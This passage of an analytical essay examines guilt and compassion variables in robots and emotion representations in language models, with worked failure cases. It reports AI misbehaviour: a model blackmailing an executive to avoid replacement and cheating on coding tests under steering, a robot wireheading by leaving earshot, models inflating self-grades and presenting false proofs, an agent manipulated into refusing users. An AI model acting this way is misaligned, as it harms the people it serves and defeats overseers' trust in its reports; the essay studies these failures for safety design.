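| Test | Guilt 57.75 | Guilt 100.5 | Guilt NaN |
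|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm if guilt > 100 | armed | disarmed | armed |
| Stay armed only if guilt ≤ 100 | armed | disarmed | disarmed |

The two tests agree for every ordinary number, so testing with realistic casualty figures would never reveal the difference. The second fails safe because it lets the robot fire only if the number is valid. It takes no extra effort to write, but a software fault can then disarm a robot that is defending soldiers.

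Neither version is safe for the care robot. If compassion were NaN, "enter if compassion > 0.7" would leave an injured woman on the floor, and "stay out only if compassion ≤ 0.7" would send the robot into her room for no reason. It would be better to check for NaN directly with isnan, as GNU recommends, and call a carer if the check finds it. This works only if a carer is available to answer.

A floor and a ceiling on guilt can turn a NaN into either no guilt or maximum guilt, depending on which the program applies first, even though the order makes no difference to ordinary values. In C, the functions fmax and fmin ignore a NaN when the other input is an ordinary number. If a program uses them to apply the floor of 0 and then the ceiling of 100, a NaN becomes 0. If it applies the ceiling first, the NaN becomes 100.

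The simplest repair for the formula itself is to replace the infinity with a separate rule that any friendly casualty disarms the robot. A finite weight would also work, but it would have to be above 200 to take the total past 100 on a high-necessity mission, where the formula halves all guilt. Anyone who later raised the maximum would need to remember to raise the weight too.

A NaN caused a crash in a machine with no emotion variable. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 381* records that a driverless race car drove into a wall on 29 October 2020. According to a team engineer quoted in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020), the steering signal became NaN during a preparatory lap with a human driver, and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car received permission to drive itself, it accelerated normally and turned into the wall. The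 team's checks covered only valid numbers. The NaN appeared on the monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators were watching a set of status flags, which were all green. A carer could just as easily miss a NaN in a guilt value on a crowded screen.

### Small harms that never count

The adaptor's formula also has a floor that can hide harm. It adds *a*(*β* − *θ*) to guilt after each harmful event, where *β* measures the harm, *θ* is the robot's guilt threshold and *a* depends on the mission. Arkin and colleagues don't say what happens when *β* is below *θ*. Taken literally, the formula then gives a negative result, and a small harm would reduce the robot's guilt. Since guilt is meant only to rise, a programmer would probably set negative values to zero, and harms below the threshold would then add no guilt.

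Suppose *θ* is 10 and *a* is 0.75. A harm of 9 gives 0.75 × (9 − 10) = −0.75, which becomes 0. Ten such harms add no guilt at all, while a single harm of 90 adds 0.75 × (90 − 10) = 60. The total harm is the same in both cases. The outcome also depends on how the robot divides the world into events. If one explosion damages ten rooms and the robot logs each room separately, its guilt stays at zero, but if it logs them together, its guilt rises by 60. (The value of *θ* is invented, and the published example leaves *θ* out.)

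One repair is to add up the harm first and subtract *θ* only once. Ten harms of 9 then add 60 points of guilt, the same as one harm of 90. But after the first 10 points of harm, every trivial harm counts in full, so a robot on a long mission would eventually lose its weapons because of minor damage such as scratched paint.

Another fix is to lower *θ* after each harm, much as a person reacts more strongly to an annoyance after several others. If *θ* falls by 1 each time, the first two harms of size 9 still add nothing, the third adds 0.75, and all ten add a total of 27. This is a reasonable compromise, but an inspector would need to know the order of the harms to check the total.

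A floor can be useful. The one in Batzorig and colleagues' deviation measure stops good behaviour from cancelling harm, but a floor on bad values treats a small harm as if it were no harm.

Rounding can create a similar floor by accident, because computers store only a limited number of digits. Boldo and colleagues describe a running sum that should grow forever but stops once each new term is too small to change the rounded total. With the 64-bit numbers that most programs use, this hardly matters for guilt. In the 16-bit format common in hardware for neural networks, the next number after 64 is 64.0625. If each small harm added 0.03, guilt would reach 64 after about 2,100 harms and stay there, because 64.03 rounds back to 64. It would never reach a maximum of 100.

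Using more digits would solve this. So would stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close the number is to each of the two nearest values it can store. Boldo and colleagues note that this makes calculations difficult to reproduce. That is a considerable drawback for a moral variable, because an inspector who replayed the same events might calculate a different level of guilt for the machine.

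### A ceiling that switches refusal off

In Kuzmenko and Shvai's disobedience benchmark, the estimated risk of a command and the moving threshold, which starts at 0.5, both stay between 0 and 1. Suppose trust is at 0.7, the benchmark's own target, and mood is at 0.5. For the partner type they call "Balanced", the published scores for the strength of the two effects are 0.5 and 0.8:

*τ* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.05

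The formula cuts the threshold to 1. If the robot refuses only when risk exceeds the threshold, it will obey every command, however dangerous, because no risk estimate can exceed 1. Three of the four partner types used in training reach this ceiling at the same trust and mood.

| Partner type | Threshold before the ceiling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.16 | 1 |
| Balanced | 1.05 | 1 |
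| Risk-seeking | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Impatient but receptive | 1.20 | 1 |

The benchmark's results suggest that its program does something else. The robot with the moving threshold refused commands regularly, which it could hardly have done if its threshold were usually 1. The program may scale the published scores down before using them. (The table is arithmetic from the formula and the published scores, not a result that Kuzmenko and Shvai report.)

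The formula's description seems to require minus signs where the formula has two plus signs. Changing them gives 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.05, which the floor raises to 0. With only the signs corrected, the robot would go from never refusing a command to refusing any command with an estimated risk above zero, which is almost all of them.

At a ceiling, the choice between "greater than" and "at least" can matter. In the noisiest of the benchmark's stress tests, the random error in the risk estimate has a standard deviation of 0.6. For a command with a true risk of 0.5, about a fifth of the estimates fall below 0 and are set to 0, and another fifth rise above 1 and are set to 1. If the threshold is also 1, a robot that refuses when the estimated risk is *at least* the threshold refuses this command about a fifth of the time, while one that refuses only when it is *greater than* the threshold never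 does.

The helicopter has the same weak point. Arkin and colleagues write the test as guilt *greater than* the maximum, but elsewhere they say the robot loses its weapons when guilt *reaches* the maximum. If a programmer used the first version and also capped guilt at the maximum of 100, guilt could never exceed 100 and so would never disarm the robot.

A simple fix for the disobedience benchmark is to cap the threshold at 0.9, so that the robot always refuses when the estimated risk is higher. How often it would also refuse commands with a lower true risk depends on how accurate the estimates are. With the noise described above, it would refuse a command with a true risk of 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

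A designer could also replace the hard limit with a curve that flattens gradually:

*τ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−4(*x* − 0.5)))

Here *x* is the threshold before any limit is applied. An *x* of 0.5 still gives 0.5, and 1.05 gives about 0.90 instead of 1. In theory the curve never reaches 1, so further changes in trust still have some effect. But few carers could calculate it in their heads, and an extreme *x* would bring the threshold so close to 1 that the curve would act almost like a ceiling.

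A variable stuck near its ceiling is also less informative. In familiar conditions, three of the benchmark's learned policies had average trust between 0.97 and 0.99. Trust has almost no room to rise from there, so people can't use it to tell whether one policy deserved more trust than the others.

### Fading and flickering

A variable that fades can cross a threshold without any new event. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe trust and mood as decaying "toward baseline", but their formula multiplies trust by a number below 1 at every step, so the baseline is zero. If trust fell by an illustrative 10 per cent a step, it would drop from 0.7 to 0.24 after ten uneventful steps. For the "Balanced" partner, this would raise the threshold by 0.23 before the ceiling applies, changing the robot's willingness to obey a risky order.

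Fading towards a chosen value *b* would repair this:

trust(*t* + 1) = *b* + (1 − *λ*)(trust(*t*) − *b*)

where *λ* is the share of the gap that closes at each step. The designer then has to decide how much a person trusts a robot that has done nothing lately.

A fading variable can also flicker. Suppose each groan from the woman behind the door adds 0.2 to the care robot's compassion, which loses a tenth of its value every minute and can't exceed 1. The robot is allowed in the room while its compassion is above 0.7. After a long series of groans, compassion settles into a pattern, rising with each groan and fading until the next.

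| Time between groans | Compassion, minute by minute | Permission to be in the room |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.00, 0.90 | always |
| 3 minutes | 0.74, 0.66, 0.60 | one minute in three |
| 4 minutes | 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.42 | never |

With groans every three minutes, compassion first passes 0.7 at the tenth groan, so the robot doesn't go in until 27 minutes after the first. That is far too late, and it then backs out and goes in again. With groans every four minutes, it never goes in. How often the groans come is a poor basis for deciding whether to attempt a rescue.

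The usual remedy for flickering is to use two thresholds, so that the robot enters above 0.7 and leaves only below 0.4. Vanderelst and Winfield's emotion-free robots used a margin for a similar reason. But two thresholds don't make the robot enter any sooner, and they make it slower to leave. If the woman turns out to be fine, the robot stays in her bedroom for the six minutes it takes compassion to fall from 0.74 to below 0.4. The number on the carer's screen also becomes harder to interpret, since at 0.5 the robot may be inside or outside depending on what happened earlier.

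The helicopter avoids flickering because its guilt doesn't fade and, as Arkin and colleagues specify, no later value can rearm it during the mission. This lock would matter if somebody made guilt fade to seem more lifelike. Suppose the helicopter loses access to its bombs at a guilt of 50. After the first attack its guilt is 57.75, and if it lost a tenth every minute, it would be below 50 two minutes later. If the program checked only the current value, the helicopter could then use its bombs again. The lock prevents this, but it also means that a single false report restricts the helicopter for the rest of the mission.

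### Emotion variables or any number?

These failures can all occur without an emotion variable. Thermostats can flicker, and a penalty-points system that ignored small offences would have the same floor as the adaptor. But some designs have fewer boundaries than others. The care robot with two fixed weights enters when 10 times the chance of injury exceeds 3. It never divides, its weights don't fade, and it has no running total to get stuck. It could still flicker if its estimate hovered around 30 per cent, and it would stay outside permanently if the estimate became NaN. The other failures come with features that designers add to make a number behave like an emotion, such as fading and a level below which nothing registers. A non-emotional score with the same features would fail in the same ways.

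Emotion variables pose a problem of their own because nobody can measure whether their values are right. If a robot often reports a 2 per cent chance of injury, its owners can check whether about 2 per cent of those cases involved an injury. But they could not use any record to tell whether a compassion of 0.02 is a faint but real reason to act or only noise. There is therefore no outside standard for the minimum of 0.5 that repaired the ratio, or for a *θ* of 10. A designer can only adjust such values until the robot's behaviour looks acceptable.

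A small affect variable is unusually easy to test. Boldo and colleagues say the best way to check a function of two 16-bit numbers is to try every possible input. Compassion and guilt stored in that format have about 4.3 billion combinations, which a computer running ten million tests a second could finish in about seven minutes. Testers would first have to specify what the robot should do at each kind of extreme, including a compassion of 0.02 with no guilt and a guilt of NaN. The test would still miss the flickering robot's failure, which depends on the order and timing of events. To find it, a tester would have to replay whole evenings, with the groans two, three and four minutes apart.

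## Who can manipulate an affect variable, and how?

Tests like these check for accidental failures, but someone who understands an affect variable can push it to an extreme on purpose. Commanders and managers can change its settings, and users and enemies can change what the robot sees and hears. A robot that learns can find ways to improve the variable's value while the harm continues. None of these methods requires the kind of code change that made an ethical robot aggressive.

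### Relabelling the mission

A commander who wanted to keep the helicopter's weapons available could rate the mission as more necessary, which would reduce the guilt added by each attack. The helicopter's first attack, which killed two civilians and damaged a building, added 57.75 points of guilt on a medium-necessity mission. It would have added 77 points on a low-necessity mission and 38.5 on a high-necessity one. The helicopter is completely disarmed when guilt reaches its maximum of 100, so a second identical attack would disarm it on the low-necessity mission, but it would take a third on the high-necessity mission.

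People can manipulate an affect variable through reports as much as through labels. In Arkin and colleagues' scenario, the robot saw the damaged building, but ground forces discovered the two deaths. If the soldiers had not reported the deaths, the attack would have added only 18.75 points to the variable. They could also have split the harm into reports that were each too small to count.

The forecast offers another way to lower guilt. If the robot had predicted the deaths and the damage, and the target's importance had allowed them, the two large penalties for misjudgement would have disappeared. The weighted sum would then have come to 1.5 points instead of 57.75. Even those 1.5 points might never reach the total, because the robot adds guilt only when harm exceeds the forecast. (These figures are arithmetic from the published weights.)

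But the ethical governor checks the forecast before the robot fires, and it might have chosen a smaller weapon or blocked the attack if the forecast had been two deaths. This check is weaker if the commander also exaggerates the target's importance, because the governor allows more harm for more important targets. Someone who exaggerates the importance of both the target and the mission weakens both the governor and the adaptor. It would be safer for a person outside the chain of command to set both labels before the mission and review any change.

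### Complaints, false reports and recorded groans

Criticism from operators and other friendly personnel also raises the helicopter's guilt, and the published design has no step for checking whether the criticism is fair. Since guilt never falls during a mission, a few people with a grudge could disarm the helicopter by complaining repeatedly. An enemy could disarm it at once by getting it to accept one false report of a friendly casualty, because that harm is meant to produce maximum guilt.

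Falsely raising a robot's guilt can only take away its weapons, but falsely raising its compassion can make it go through a door. The care robot whose compassion rose with each groan would also respond to a recording, and a recording of one groan a minute would send it through the door after four minutes. Its compassion would not rise for a woman lying unconscious and silent, because the variable responds to displays of distress, which are easy to fake and sometimes absent when help is most urgent.

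Researchers have tried emotional pressure on software agents, though not on agents with an explicit guilt variable. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent, Ash, had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. When one of the six confronted Ash, it apologised and offered to remove that researcher's name.

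The researcher rejected that offer and every later one. Ash then showed him the document, deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and agreed to leave the chat server. After that, it refused to answer other users. It would not, however, erase its whole memory file. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the pressure worked because Ash had done something wrong, whereas agents in another case in the study had recognised a manipulation and resisted it. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told it that the server was Ash's own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

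This is a single case from a study that set out to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they are. It does help show that a guilt variable would need to depend on the harm done rather than on the number of complaints. If each complaint had raised Ash's guilt, the variable would have made the problem worse. With guilt tied to the harm, six names in one post would have counted once, however often the researcher complained, and removing the names might have been enough.

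*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) measures how often pressure leads language models to break a rule. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a simulated company. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for an uncertified supplier. When the prompt described the regulation without commanding obedience and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, an employee's urgent deadline cut compliance to 9 per cent or less in every model. When the prompt also told the models to follow all laws whatever the user asked, compliance returned to 100 per cent in one model but was only 0 to 45 per cent in the other eleven.

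Two details make the result less dramatic. Some models were already low without a deadline, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 8 per cent. The certified suppliers also took seven or eight days to deliver, while the others took two or three, so the deadline was a practical reason to break the rule as well as a form of pressure. *Under Pressure* (2026), which varies the emotional tone of a follow-up message to small language models, has a similar problem. Its "shame" message says that others solved similar problems easily, but its "pressure" message also says that a shortcut is acceptable, so a model that then takes the shortcut may be responding to the permission rather than the emotional tone.

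*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) warns in its ethics statement that emotional context can alter an agent's decisions even when nobody intends it to, so the user need not be an attacker. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 customer-service and similar tasks with simulated users who were angry, afraid, disgusted, sad or happy. In the telecom tasks, even the stronger models broke policy in up to about 91 per cent of cases under some conditions. The main results include no emotionally neutral user for comparison, so they can't show how much of this the emotions caused.

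### A robot that turns down the volume

The robot itself can become the manipulator if its designer uses an emotion as a reward. Suppose a care robot learns by trial and error and earns 1 − *D* every minute, where *D* is the distress it registers on the woman's behalf, computed from what its microphone picks up. She is groaning behind the door. (The figures are invented.)

| Action | Her distress | Distress the robot registers | Reward |
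|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Go in and help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Roll out of earshot | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The designer wanted the robot to help, but it gets the most reward by rolling away. Looking further ahead doesn't change this. If the robot values each future minute at 0.9 of the one before, staying out of earshot for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Helping once is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, even if the woman is then completely well for ever.

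This is an example of wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves the general case. If manipulation is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most *r* < 1, then manipulation beats honest work by at least 1 − *r* (0.2 in the example), however patient the agent is.

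They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, it still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade set its reward.

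A robot that reports its own guilt is similar to a model that grades itself. When models graded themselves, they inflated their grades most on summaries, where quality is hard to judge, and much less on classifying film reviews. Judging moral harm is usually more like grading summaries. But Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic answers right while inflating its grades.

### Agents trained on guilt and hunger

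In experiments with emotion-based rewards, agents have usually had no way to tamper with the emotion, so the results show what such rewards do when the measurement is honest. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave simulated agents an energy level that they had to keep near a set point. One agent could fetch food, and its partner was trapped and could only wait to be fed. The drive *D* grew as energy moved away from the set point, and the agent earned reward whenever *D* fell:

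reward = *β*(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

Here *β* is a constant that sets the size of the reward. In some versions, the agent's drive also included half of its partner's drive. The agent learned how its own energy produced its own "emotional expression", a list of five numbers, and then estimated its partner's energy from its partner's expression.

| What the agent had | Steps both survived in a small grid world |
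|---|---|
| Information about the partner's state | about 350 |
| A share in the partner's drive | about 2,150 |
| Both | about 2,600 to 2,800 |

For Yoshida and Man's agents, knowing about a partner's hunger made almost no difference to helping until that hunger affected their own reward. This is the best evidence here that an emotion variable can motivate help. But putting the partner's need into the reward also gives an agent a reason to tamper with its reading of that need. These agents couldn't look away from their partner's expression or alter it, and the partner couldn't fake it. They helped to some extent even when their reading of expressions was random and untrained (about 1,100 to 1,600 steps), so helpful behaviour doesn't prove that an agent has read a need correctly.

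Rewarding falls in a partner's distress and penalising rises gives some protection against manipulation by the agent. An agent that made its partner hungry and then fed it would first lose reward and at best regain the same amount. If the designer rewarded only falls, the agent could gain reward by causing distress and then relieving it.

Guilt has had a similar trial. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used data from 40 people who had chosen between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well. From the participants' happiness ratings, they estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad outcome when they had made the choice themselves. The estimate, 1.118, became the weight on a guilt penalty for pairs of learning agents playing a similar game:

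penalty = weight × how far the partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average

The penalty applied only when an agent had chosen the lottery.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return | Inequality between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 | 1.55 |
| People | 48.4% | – | – |

Guilt clearly changed what the agents did, and agents using the guilt weight taken from people made choices closest to human ones. Guilt also lowered the total return, though part of the drop may be the guilt penalty itself, since the agents' rewards include it.

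The match with people may be luck. The weight's standard error was 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt, and Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. The estimate also measures happiness points on a scale of 0 to 100, but the game multiplies it by a payoff, so the units don't carry over. If participants had rated happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved almost as if they had no guilt.

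The agents couldn't falsify their guilt, but they could avoid it without helping their partners. A typical lottery paid 15 above or below its average, so its expected penalty was 1.118 × 15 / 2, or about 8.4. The published formula therefore implies that an agent would turn down a lottery that paid both players up to 8.4 more on average than the safe option, and would incur no guilt for what its partner lost. Some people would call that considerate, because it spares the partner a gamble. But a care robot might similarly learn to stay out of the bedroom, because only its actions could make it guilty.

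Human empathy has a related weakness. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, notes that sharing someone's pain can lead people to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping. Wyrick's network learned a two-player game from examples labelled with the best move, including when to help a partner who had run out of energy. A network trained on labels has no emotion-based reward to exploit, but someone has to know the right answer for each example.

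### Keeping the number out of reach

The most obvious defence is to store the variable where the robot can't write to it. Shapira and colleagues' agents could edit all their own files, including their instructions. An impostor who copied an owner's display name and opened a new private chat got an agent to delete its memory and settings. A guilt record in those files would have been deleted too. Separate storage would prevent this and also stop a robot from lowering its guilt by rewriting its account of events, as an EMA agent can.

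Blocking direct edits to the stored distress value wouldn't stop the robot from rolling out of earshot, because that changes the input. A better rule is that distress never falls just because information is missing. Ramanayake and Nallur's emotion-free robot already worked this way, since the resident's wellbeing score dropped the longer she was out of sight. With that rule, leaving would make the reward worse. The robot might then follow her everywhere, so the designer would need to protect her privacy separately.

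Measuring harm independently helps against both false complaints and flattering self-reports. A nurse who examined the woman could correct the robot's estimate, and a damage assessor outside the unit could correct the helicopter's. This takes time, and an assessor can lie or make mistakes. Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

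If the variable can only restrict the robot, someone who manipulates it can't gain new capabilities or access. But they can still stop the robot from serving people, as Ash's silence towards its other users shows. Designers could limit how much one person's complaints can add to the variable before somebody checks them, and let an authenticated owner restore service. Ash's owner restored it with one message, which is convenient but would also let anyone who could impersonate him do the same.

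### Can blame correct a robot?

These defences make a robot less responsive to criticism, but The Gradient's essay on punishing robots argues that it should be more responsive. The essay claims that fixed rules aren't enough for human social life, so a useful robot must learn from experience. People learn what to do in unfamiliar situations partly from other people's blame. Since any robot will sometimes make moral mistakes, it needs machine guilt to turn blame into better behaviour. This state would have to represent that the robot had done wrong and how serious the wrong was. It would then have to change how the robot evaluates its possible actions, but it wouldn't need to be painful.

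The case for learning from criticism is strong, but it's less clear that the learning needs guilt. Dargasz's delivery robot learned its rules from a judge's corrections, without a guilt variable. A guilt value of 0.8 would have signaled that something was wrong, but not what the robot should do instead.

Ash is a harder case for the argument because it responded readily to blame. It admitted the wrong, but its accuser decided how serious the wrong was, and Ash's concessions went far beyond asking for consent next time. A defender could fairly reply that the essay requires robots to respond to blame *properly*. To do that, the robot must judge whether the blame is deserved, how much correction it warrants, and when it has done enough, and a guilt variable can only record the result of that judgement.

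Using guilt as a negative reward would also undermine the purpose, because a robot that loses reward whenever someone blames it has an incentive to avoid its critics or hide its mistakes. The essay's version is better because guilt leads directly to a revision, and the robot isn't rewarded for keeping guilt low.

Adding a fixed amount of guilt for each violation could also make a robot more likely to break rules. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded regulation until the prompt mentioned a small, unlikely fine, and then obeyed only 34 per cent of the time. The model apparently treated the fine as the cost of breaking the rule. A planning robot that could predict that an intrusion would add 0.2 to its guilt might similarly treat that increase as an acceptable consequence of intruding.

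The same experiment suggests a gentler way to correct an agent. When someone asked a neutral question such as "can you double-check that?", models that had broken the rule often switched to a certified supplier, while models that had followed the rule kept their choice 80 to 100 per cent of the time. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant of the twelve, was the exception. It tended to abandon choices that followed the rule and keep those that broke it.

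## Do emotion representations inside language models change the answer?

Most of the capable AI systems of 2026 are language models, and nobody programmed an affect variable into them. They learn by predicting text that people wrote, and a model can better predict what a frightened or ashamed character will do next if it has some internal representation of fear or shame. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found such representations in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening and weakening them.

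### Finding an emotion in a network

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the part that goes with an emotion, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it, without naming the emotion. They did this for 171 emotions, including guilt, remorse and compassion, and recorded the activations that the stories produced:

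*v*ₑ = average activations for emotion *e* − average activations across all emotions

The result is a direction among the activations, called an emotion vector, with patterns that appear in emotionally neutral conversations removed. The further the activations point in that direction, the higher the reading for the emotion.

The readings respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the "terrified" reading.

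The researchers strengthen an emotion by adding its vector to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is a twentieth of the activations' typical size, and a negative strength weakens the emotion.

### More desperation, more blackmail

In one experiment, the model played a company's email assistant. It learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version so often recognised the situation as a test that it didn't blackmail anyone.

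In another experiment, the model had to write a function that summed lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. The test lists happened to follow a regular pattern, so the model could pass the tests with a shortcut that gave wrong answers for other lists.

| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More desperation | 72% | 100% |
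| Less desperation | 0% | 0% |
| More calm | 0% | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5 per cent when the researchers set desperation at −0.1 to about 70 per cent when they set it at +0.1. Because they changed the emotion themselves, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. They call such effects "functional emotions", a term that implies nothing about whether the model has feelings, and say that emotions are only one of several causes of the behaviour.

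*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a critique published in June 2026, objects that the representations alter the model's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things. The objection matters less for safety, since the threat is just as bad for the executive whether or not the desperation behind it is a real emotion. But it is a reason not to assume that human psychology will predict what each vector does.

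Some of the results were hard to predict. Happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, while reducing nervousness increased it. Anger increased it up to a strength of about 0.025, but at 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Judged by the blackmail rate alone, this would have looked like an improvement. Arkin's helicopter was guaranteed never to gain access to another weapon as guilt increased, but there is no comparable guarantee for anger here.

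Keeping the model calm isn't a complete solution either, because raising calm, happiness or love made it more likely to flatter users, and lowering them made it harsher. When a user claimed to have painted future events, the unsteered model disagreed politely. With love at +0.1 it encouraged the belief, and with calm at −0.1 it ordered the user, in capital letters, to see a psychiatrist.

### Compassion, remorse and moral judgment

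Emotional words can also influence a model's moral judgments without any steering. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion, such as "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models then rated the acceptability of each version from 1 to 7.

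The tests also used claims about what people deserve, in closely matched groups. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. A "flip" means that adding the same emotion to every claim in a group made the unreasonable claims score higher on average than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Flips (positive / negative) |
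|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |

Compassion had the largest effect of the positive emotions. In situations where most people agree on the verdict, it raised ratings by 1.91 points in Qwen-3-8B and 1.79 in Llama-3.1-8B. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it unexpectedly made acts seem more acceptable, raising ratings in the same situations by 1.79 points in Qwen-3-30B and 0.76 in Llama-3.3-70B.

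The remorse result, which Saim and Jiang call paradoxical, may match how people judge. Four people rated 100 of the situations, and all four also gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse. Someone who feels remorse at least recognises that something is wrong. The human ratings otherwise showed no consistent pattern, and four people are too few to show how people in general respond.

The size of the models' shifts is less certain. The prompt told the models to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which encourages them to report a change. Some of the rewritten versions also began "Out of compassion", which gives the narrator a good motive that can reasonably improve a verdict. The flips are harder to defend, because the reasonable and unreasonable claims carried the same emotion. But the study had no emotionally neutral rewording, so we can't tell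 how many flips would have happened without the added emotion.

These results matter if a care home uses a language model to review its robot's logs. An entry that reads "Feeling remorse, I entered the bedroom" might get a milder verdict than "I entered the bedroom". Expressing the robot's guilt variable in words could bias the reviewer in the robot's favour, so the reviewing model should probably see only a record of what happened.

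### Emotion and the cost of fairness

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared how models and people weigh emotion against cost. In their game, one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before deciding, the observer reports how pleasant and how intense their emotion is. The researchers tested 1,017 people and 4,068 model agents, 1,017 from each of four models.

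People punished more when the split was less fair, and less when punishment cost more. The models' punishment jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and stayed high however unfair the split became. The researchers then estimated how much each factor helped predict the decisions.

| | Pleasantness of emotion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 31% |
| o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models | 43% and 41% | within the range for all four models |
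| All four models | – | 11% to 28% |

The low weight on cost is partly to be expected, because the models, unlike the people, had no money to give up. The models were also fairly old. GPT-3.5 even punished more as the cost rose, while the two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost and closer to people.

In another experiment, asking models to report their emotions made them punish more, as it did people. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models could mention emotional considerations in their reasoning, so that users know when these affect an answer. But if reporting an emotion also strengthens its effect, asking for these reports changes the behaviour they were meant to reveal. Overseers can avoid this by reading the model's activations, which adds nothing to the conversation.

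The models may still have reacted to having an extra task rather than to its emotional content. Liu and colleagues checked this in people by replacing the emotion report with a maths problem, and people punished more after reporting emotions than after the maths problem. Their main results don't include this comparison for the models.

### Written and learned variables

Emotion vectors differ from the affect variables in earlier systems in several ways that matter for safety.

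| | Variable that a designer writes | Representation that a model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The designer, through a formula | Training, mostly without anyone planning it |
| Who can read it? | Anyone with the log | Anyone with the activations and a suitable vector |
| Can people bound it? | Yes, with a floor, ceiling or lock | Only partly, since limiting one vector leaves other representations free |
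| How long does it last? | Until it fades or someone resets it | It follows the passage that the model is processing |
| What can a reading miss? | Anything the formula leaves out | Causes that lie outside the chosen vectors |

A care robot's compassion variable always describes the robot, but a high reading on a language model's emotion vector may reflect someone else's emotion. In one blackmail test, the desperation vector's activation rose sharply when the model read an executive's plea to keep his affair quiet. The model uses the same vectors for users, fictional characters and itself. A monitor that flags high desperation readings could therefore raise an alarm whenever a desperate person asked for help.

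Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal inside the model that tracks a character's emotion throughout a conversation, but found no convincing one. The model may instead use earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant. Their emotion vectors therefore can't replace a running total of past harm, such as the helicopter's guilt variable.

The readings may also miss the cause of the behaviour. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the vectors may track the model's situation, such as having few options left, because people describe such situations in emotional language. In one case from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The desperation reading rose while the model struggled and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, so someone watching for desperation would have become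 less concerned just as the model went wrong. The readings for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

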